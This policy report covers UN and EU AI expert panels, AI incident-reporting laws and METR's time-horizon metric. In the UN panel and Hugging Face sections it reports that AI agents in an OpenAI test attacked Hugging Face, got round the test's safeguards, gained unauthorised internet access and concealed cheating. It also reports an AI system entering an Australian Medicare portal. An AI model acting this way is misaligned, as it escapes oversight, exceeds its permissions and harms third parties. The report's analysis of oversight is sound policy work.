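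Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report leaves open how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. They have a point, since Joëlle Barral worked at Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce when the General Assembly appointed them to the panel. Researchers in industry know things that academics do not, but the EU, unlike the UN, bars employees of AI providers from its own panel.

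In September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer. During an OpenAI test, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to dpa-AFX, the brief found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a tool not designed for communication between them. It also found that the agents got around the test's safeguards, obtained internet access without permission and concealed attempts to cheat.

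METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published the same two figures on 26 August after its own investigation, so the panel was probably relying on other people's inquiries rather than records it had obtained from OpenAI. The panel added an interpretation of the incident. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now been present at once outside a laboratory. The members concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents.

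The brief came out about a month after METR's report, as ministers gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The same day, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. The timing is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because diplomats presumably agreed the declaration's wording before they could read the brief. Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the brief and noted the call for states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. In his speech to the Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, according to El Cronista's *UN*.

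States can at least discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together. Delegates had five days to read the preliminary report. The next annual report will feed into a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, but no state has a duty to respond to either report.

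Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects instead to the panel's language. He credits the July report with one sensible statement, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but thinks the report as a whole obscures who is responsible. The September brief, which describes agents that "sacrifice" themselves for the group, is probably open to the same objection. The wording matters because a government that blames the agents may overlook the engineers who gave them a route to the internet.

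### The EU panel and its alert

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The European Commission appoints up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their declarations of interest.

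The Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the Act came into force. National quotas were part of the difficulty. Member states insisted that each should have at least one expert if a qualified person applied, and that four-fifths of the panel should come from the EU and neighbouring countries. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus could supply someone ready for the work. Zenner wanted people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that build them.

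The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one member from every EU country. The members include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, whose organisations all test models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the panel.

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground lets them flag a powerful model that nobody has classified.

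Suppose a few members suspect that a model sold in Europe is helping novices attack hospital computers. An alert would go through these steps.

1. *Gathering evidence.* If the members need company documents, one of them, acting as rapporteur, must win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents.
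2. *Voting.* A majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of the 60, must approve the alert. The text has to name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the reasons.
3. *Deciding.* The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can stop the clock by asking for more information.
4. *Acting or closing.* The AI Office can use its powers to demand documents, test the model or require the company to reduce the risk. It must tell the AI Board, where member states sit, before it does so. Otherwise it closes the alert.

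This is a real duty to respond, and a much faster one than the British minister's duty to reply to the Climate Change Committee. However, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read documents that a company supplies, so most of the 31 people voting for an alert might have to rely on colleagues' accounts of evidence they cannot see. The AI Office must give the panel reasons if it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. Members earn fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would apparently be unpaid for writing an alert on their own initiative.

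As of 1 December 2026, neither the panel nor the Commission had announced an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members were still working out the scope of their initial work on cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control when they first met in person on 23 November. It mentions no alert. The panel was less than six months old, and for two of those months the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on developers, so it would be unfair to call the power to issue alerts a failure.

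The members had some effect in the autumn. At a special meeting on 9 October they discussed the summer's loss-of-control incidents, and afterwards they contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November the AI Office sent the companies questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and what the companies had changed since. This is the clearest case of one of the four bodies helping to start the collection of evidence that the public did not have. The members did not need to issue an alert, because the AI Office was already investigating. An alert would matter more if they noticed something that officials had missed or preferred not to pursue.

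The independence rules cover ties to developers more thoroughly than other commitments. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, also leads The Future Society, a nonprofit. In November it joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act in full, including with fines and the removal of models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is not improper, and an expert with no views on AI regulation would be hard to find, but companies that receive an alert may well bring it up.

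### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has no statutory basis. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and Bengio led more than 100 contributing experts. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, so government advisers could comment on passages but not block them. The United States supported the first edition but reportedly declined to back this one.

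Bengio's team deals with disagreement mainly by describing it. In the first full edition, in January 2025, it reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance of a very severe outcome. A minister can use that sentence more safely than an average of the three views. The interim edition of May 2024 also included individual reservations. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that he was broadly content with the text but found some of its language too negative about AI.

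Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other companies commented on the 2026 draft. They could correct mistakes about their own products but had no duty to disclose anything new.

The shorter updates are probably the team's best idea. The team published one in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and another in November on technical safeguards. The full 2026 edition followed in early February, shortly before an international summit in India. Governments received all three documents within about four months.

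The report makes no recommendations to follow up, and its influence shows mainly in the terms others use. The UN panel's July report, for example, explains the "evidence dilemma" in much the same terms as the 2026 edition. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel. He is also a member of the EU panel and helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Governments should therefore not count the same warning from all three bodies as three independent opinions.

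### The American committee

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. On paper, its mandate is the closest of the four to monitoring frontier AI. The committee must advise the President on American competitiveness, the workforce and the state of the science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence". Congress exempted it from the rule that most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless renewed.

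The Act became law on 1 January 2021 and required a first report within a year. The Commerce Secretary did not name the members until April 2022, so the deadline passed before the committee had any members. The 27 original members came from companies, universities and nonprofits. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI was chair, and James Manyika of Google was her deputy. The committee published its first report in May 2023, followed by a series of shorter findings and recommendations.

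In its 2023 report, the committee asked for a senior official to take charge of AI in each federal agency. President Biden's order that October told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his budget office kept the posts in its guidance that April, so they have survived a change of party, which few AI policies have done. The committee can claim only part of the credit, because other groups had wanted something similar and a 2020 order had already told agencies to name a responsible official.

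Later in 2023 the committee recommended a federal system for reporting harm from AI, similar to those for reporting side effects from medicines. Three years later, developers still have no federal duty to report such harm, and nothing links California's reporting rules or the bills in Congress to the committee's paper. The committee's first recommendation needed only a presidential order telling agencies to reorganise, but a reporting system would have placed a burden on companies, and an advisory committee does not protect politicians from criticism for imposing one.

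In January 2025 the committee prepared recommendations for the incoming President. It appears to have published nothing substantial since, although the statute that made it permanent is still in force. When the White House wanted a study of AI risks in October 2026, it went to a different group, the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The law allows this because Congress did not require anyone to consult the committee.

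### Size, speed and access

Smaller panels have not always been quicker. The American committee was the smallest of the four and missed its first deadline by 16 months, while a group of more than 100 produced three reports in one winter. The number of members is also a poor guide to how many people do the writing. The EU's rules assign each task to a rapporteur and two contributors, and the safety report has a small core of writers with staff support from the British government. The other members mostly comment, vote or lend their names, which can still be valuable when 193 governments have to take the result seriously.

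Most panels have been slow to start. The UN took ten months to get from its resolution to a first report, and the EU took almost two years to appoint anyone. Once they were working, the UN and EU panels both responded to the summer's incidents within weeks of taking them up. Yearly reports go out of date between editions, so the UN panel's briefs and the safety report's updates are useful.

Government testers can work much faster than expert panels. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published cyber tests within six days in response to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Its engineers could do this because Anthropic had let them use the model. But the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A panel of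 eminent scientists could not have helped much at that point, because it would have had the same published documents as everyone else.

Since August the EU panel has been able to seek unpublished evidence through the Commission's enforcement powers, but it has barely begun to do so. Even the officials who hold those powers still lack information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

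### Is a summary of public knowledge enough?

The obvious criticism of such panels is that they tell governments what anyone could have read. This is almost entirely true of three of the four bodies. They cannot compel a company to disclose anything, and some of their members had already published their views under their own names. On this view, despite months of drafting and careful geographical balance, the panels produce a literature review that is out of date when it appears.

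Expert panels do useful work by reading and summarising the research. Thousands of papers on AI appear every month, many of them contradictory and some written by companies about their own products. Few ministries employ anyone who can tell a sound test from a bad one. The United Nations report says most countries lack that expertise, and for them a short agreed summary may be the only advice they get that does not come from a seller. It also saves delegates from arguing again at every meeting about whether AI agents can do a week's work. Where the experts disagree, governments can learn from a description of the disagreement which claims they should not base a law on.

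But an agreed summary is useful in this way only if its evidence covers what matters, and a panel cannot correct for results that a developer has not shared. Forty experts reading an incomplete record may even give it more authority than it deserves. The value of their work therefore depends on who receives it. Officials in Ghana or Uruguay could learn a great deal from the UN report, while British officials probably learn more from their own engineers, who have tested the models.

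## What information reaches governments, and how late?

Governments can learn more from company filings, tests, employees and surveys than from expert panels, but much of this information arrives only when a model goes on sale or after something has gone wrong. Most deadlines for reporting incidents start when the developer notices a problem, so the time it goes unnoticed adds to the delay.

| Channel | What it reveals | What it misses | Who can withhold it | When it arrives |
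|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Test results and safeguards for a released model | Models that only the company uses | Developer, by redacting | Release day |
| Internal-use summaries | The developer's own view of in-house risks | Underlying test results | Developer | About every three months |
| Compute notices | That a large model is coming | What it can do | Developer, if it avoids the EU market | Within two weeks of knowing |
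| Incident reports | Harm and its causes | Most near misses, and anything unnoticed | Developer, by deciding that an event does not qualify | 1 to 15 days after discovery |
| Pre-release access | How a model performs in officials' tests | In-house versions | Developer, where access is voluntary | Days or weeks before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily use inside the company | Whatever the company keeps from them | Developer | Possibly the same day |
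| Whistleblowers | What managers left out | What staff do not know | The employee | Unpredictable |
| Official surveys | How widely firms and workers use AI | Frontier capabilities | Respondents | Weeks to more than a year |

### Reports that arrive on release day

California requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on a model before or when it deploys the model, under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). If a developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in February and starts selling it in June, this main public report isn't due until June. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.

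The European Union's AI Office gets more detail at about the same time. Companies can sign its *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign send the office a "Model Report" by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact this report only where national security law requires it. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally update the report at least every six months. In the example, the office would have the full report in June or early July, when the company's engineers would have been using the model since February.

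### Models that only the company uses

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the company in the example never sold its model, it would never have to publish a transparency report on it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that companies had in-house for weeks or months before announcing or launching them. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would also help their competitors.

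An in-house model can be riskier than the version customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which companies design to comply with any request. Some internal systems can also read private code, start training runs and use other AI systems.

California and New York both try to cover this period. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the schedule. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a state office must agree to it in New York. A quarterly summary can still come too late. If a developer in Anthropic's position had filed on 20 February and 20 May, the state would have received its first summary covering Mythos Preview six weeks after the public announcement.

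With these summaries, officials also depend on the developer's judgment. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state receives the underlying test data or can independently verify the summary. Developers can keep changing an internal system without issuing a new version, and neither law defines which changes require a new disclosure between reports.

How far the EU's rules cover internal use is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties the rules to placing a model on the EU market. A recital in the Act excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about a model that writes the code for the company's next product. The Code of Practice gives some support for covering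 internal use, because a Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop or test other models. But that report is due only when the model goes on the market.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill has the same weakness. Officials could demand code, data and model weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), but Kwon and Casper find that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only in-house. Officials would also need to know beforehand which company to ask.

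### Notice of a large training run

A compute notice can arrive before a model exists. The two-week limit in the European Commission's *Article 52* also starts when a developer learns that a model will cross the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers plan large training runs and reserve computing power well ahead, so they usually know the total before training ends. In the example, the Commission could hear about the model the previous autumn.

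The notice identifies who is building a large model but reveals little about what it will be able to do. It is also becoming less informative. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules say they assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They also warned in July 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier, and asked for a foresight unit to do it.

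Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal for Britain, published by GovAI, would have produced a more useful notice. Developers would also have reported training time and the number, type and location of chips, ideally a month before training began and a month before deployment. A policy manager and two technical experts could have run the pilot. Participation would have been voluntary, though, so a company with an alarming result could have declined to take part.

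### What counts as an incident?

In the EU, California and New York, developers must report some incidents without waiting for a model release. The EU rule, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires reports "without undue delay". The numerical deadlines in the EU column come from the Code, so a company that has not signed it has no fixed number of days to report.

| | EU | California | New York |
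|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cyber breaches, including theft of model weights | Death or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models; catastrophic harm; deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California |
| When the clock starts | Developer knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that it happened, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief |
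| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline in the Code | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Follow-up | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional | Optional |
| Public agency's report | None in the Code | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |
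| In force | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The definitions probably matter more than the deadlines. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory would have to tell the EU within five days. California counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that cost hospitals $400 million but injured nobody could fall outside that definition.

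New York's reporting trigger is stricter than California's because a company cannot wait until it is certain before reporting, although Delaney and colleagues call the two texts substantially identical. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* rightly presents it as an improvement on California's law.

California and New York both allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if the state approves it. New York requires that it still receive copies of the reports, but California's version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require that anything be sent to the state. If Congress passed a federal rule and California approved it, the state could stop receiving reports from companies that chose to follow that rule.

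*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. The EU's incident reports must mention patterns connected to the incident, which can include near misses, but developers only have to file a report after a reportable incident. The Code also asks companies to keep records from the start, out of concern that records could be lost or overwritten before a company realised it needed them.

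### Testers and employees

Officials who test a model before its release gather their own evidence about it. But Mulani and Whittlestone thought such access should supplement written reports, because companies run some tests that a government cannot, some facts about a model cannot be learned by using it, and a finished model is available only late in development. Access can also be brief. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release.

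In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could monitor a model during the months when only employees use it, before any of the release-day reports appear.

The closest established example, which Kwon and Casper mention, is the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants, who work for a government regulator and can see monitoring data in real time. A company that invites an evaluator, however, can later withdraw access, and a government would learn what the evaluator sees only if the evaluator's agreement with the company allowed it.

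Employees may know what their company left out of a report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who give the Attorney General or a federal authority evidence of a specific and substantial danger, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who noticed a problem would have to rely on general employment law. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's act. The Code's drafters asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

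### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the attack and of the company's discovery. The table counts the three legal deadlines from 20 July, when OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened or fell due |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
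| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | New York's deadline, had its law been in force |
| 25 July | The EU Code's deadline for a cyber breach |
| 4 August | California's deadline, if the incident qualified |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI questions about the summer's incidents |

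The EU duty is the most likely to have applied. OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers cyberattacks and a model's whole life cycle. It could have argued, though, that a model not yet on the EU market fell outside the Act. The Code's deadline fell eight days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission has since said that it received incident reports from the companies, but has not said when they arrived.

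California's law probably did not require a report. Nobody was hurt and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the only plausible ground for requiring one is deception of the developer. The UN panel found that the agents had concealed attempts to cheat, but the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This evaluation tested hacking ability, and whether it was also "designed to elicit" deception is a legal question that the developer decides first.

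A public monitor would have learned about the attack on 16 July, when the victim announced it. Until 20 July, OpenAI could not have told the monitor who was responsible, because OpenAI did not know. Even under a duty to report instantly, its report would have come a week after the attack ended. An evaluator reading the logs inside OpenAI might have shortened that delay.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

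In June 2026 an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September, at least nine weeks later.

None of the three sets of rules would clearly have produced an earlier warning. In California, access to a portal would almost certainly not have been reportable without injury or enormous damage. It might have counted as a serious cyber breach under the EU Code, but the report would have gone to Brussels. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office will be able to send them to "other governmental entities", but only from 2027.

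Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the records to report a breach, and an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. An Australian monitor that relied on this duty would therefore probably also have learned of the intrusion only in September. A rule requiring developers to promptly tell a government when their model has entered its systems would be simple to write, but it would have helped here only if the developer had noticed the intrusion before September.

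### Asking firms and workers

Official surveys provide information without relying on a few developers. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and publishes the results quickly. In late 2025 it widened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The share of firms answering yes jumped, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

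Some members of Congress want more such data. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, with better data collection as one of their two main aims. One bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter.

GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If a company buys a chatbot, loses a tenth of its sales and cuts 100 call-centre jobs, its managers may not know how many of those jobs the chatbot replaced, and they have reasons to prefer one answer. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the first few months, and no employer said it had.

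Adding questions about AI use to labour and business surveys seems better than adding questions about what caused staffing changes, because people can answer questions about use from experience. A clerk knows whether she used AI last week, but not why her manager left a vacancy unfilled. Neither kind of question would reveal much about frontier AI development, because the few companies doing it would have little effect on the results of a survey of thousands of firms.

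### Confidential reports and trade secrets

In California, developers can redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check the redactions. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only officials who need to know may read the summaries.

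Some of this secrecy is sensible. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex on how a company guards its models against its own staff, because the details could help a thief. They consider reporting on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing commercially sensitive details of training only with governments, and information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other developers. A developer would have to contribute its own information to receive anyone else's. They admit that this division is hard to apply, because a method for making a model follow instructions can be both a safety measure and a product improvement.

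Trade secrecy justifies withholding information from competitors much more than from a government that can protect it. Leaks are a real risk, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought a small unit with strict security would be unlikely to cause one. They also warned that a company required to report alarming test results may decide to run fewer tests, so they suggested assurances about how officials would use the results, perhaps including protection from liability. California is exposed to this problem because it asks for a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company can report less by assessing less.

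### What developers do not know

Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that even AI companies are still discovering what their own systems can do, a problem that better reporting laws cannot solve. She borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. On this view, developers lack the knowledge they would need to list their risks on a reporting form.

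The Hugging Face attack supports her view. For a week, no report could have included the most important fact about the attack, because OpenAI had not yet worked it out.

Independent testing can produce information that nobody had before. In the system that Kolt and colleagues propose, officials who receive a report can ask for more information or run further tests with outside auditors. They can also compare reports from several developers and notice patterns that no single company could see. METR's investigation was a small example of outsiders adding to what a company knew, though it came after the attack and depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

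Testing narrows the gap but does not close it, because testers mostly find what they think to look for, and a model may behave differently once it has new tools or a longer task. Howell's objection is therefore a strong argument against a monitor that only collects forms, and a reason to hire people who can design their own tests.

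## How are AI capabilities measured over time?

A monitoring body that designs its own tests still has to compare this year's results with last year's. This soon becomes difficult because once the best models get nearly full marks on a test, researchers move on to harder questions, whose scores have no fixed relation to the old ones. No government yet publishes an official series that solves this problem, but research groups, companies and public bodies have built several candidates. METR expresses ability in terms of how long tasks take humans, Epoch AI places models on a statistical scale, and the OECD asks experts to assign levels. Anthropic reports how much of its research it delegates to its model.

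### Timing people, then testing models

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score every task. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data files, after working out the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

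The researchers then timed people with an average of about five years' relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, METR would count it as a two-hour task. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

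Next they ran each model about eight times on every task. They put the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, and counted each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often as tasks get longer. To summarise this, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100 per cent, to each model's results. Their formula is equivalent to:

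**odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β**

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4. The task length is t, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

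A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone, as people often assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new values, explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

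The people METR timed also knew nothing about the projects beforehand. When METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

### Claude Opus 4.5, worked through

Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the method, rounds the first figure to 4 hours and 50 minutes. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are enough to recover the whole curve relating task length to success rate.

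1. At 27 minutes the odds are 4, so (289 ÷ 27)^β = 4.
2. Dividing gives 10.7^β = 4. Taking natural logarithms, β = ln 4 ÷ ln 10.7, or about 0.585.
3. A 95 per cent chance means odds of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so (289 ÷ t)^0.585 = 19.
4. Solving for t gives 289 ÷ 154, or about 1.9 minutes.

| Success rate | Odds | Task length | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 289 minutes | METR's estimate |
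| 80% | 4 | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 | About 7 minutes | Arithmetic |
| 95% | 19 | About 2 minutes | Arithmetic |

The last two rows assume that the curve holds that far out, which is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure a 95 per cent horizon with confidence, and success rates in their results jump at about one minute, where one set of tasks gives way to another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. If so, cutting a task from 27 minutes to 2 would help the model less than the formula implies, and the model's true 95 per cent horizon could be even shorter.

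The answer is also sensitive to the inputs. If the 80 per cent horizon had been 40 minutes, the same steps would have given a 95 per cent horizon of more than four minutes. Even so, the calculation can help officials see that a horizon of "five hours" does not mean they can hand over half a day's work unchecked. Where a mistake would be serious, the 80 per cent figure is the better one to quote, and METR publishes it for every model on its chart.

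### Keeping the horizon up to date

To continue the series, METR has to keep adding long tasks, because it can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails a reasonable number of them. A new evaluation needs about 1,000 runs. In theory they take a day, but METR reports that the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Staff first adjust the harness on a small practice set to draw out what the model can do, and after the runs, people check suspicious ones for cheating.

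In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, though the model had not changed. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations and lowered several recent estimates. Statistical agencies revise GDP similarly, and a government using the series would need to state which version a figure comes from.

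By 2026 the estimates had become very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the tests again in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The series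 had covered only work that is scored automatically. It now includes some evidence about work that is not, though this evidence is harder to convert into a number of hours.

The trend is more dependable than the value for any one model. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together and leaves the growth rate much the same. An outside check by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

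Policymakers can use the series to judge how quickly AI is moving from small tasks to whole projects, mostly in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends in those fields but very different horizons, so a 12-hour horizon in software does not imply a 12-hour horizon in legal or nursing work.

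METR has also tried measuring AI capabilities in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR's test case was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 worth of time on each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models, allowed up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure could be more useful to a finance ministry than one based on hours because it includes the cost of experiments, but so far it covers only one contest.

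### Joining old tests to new ones

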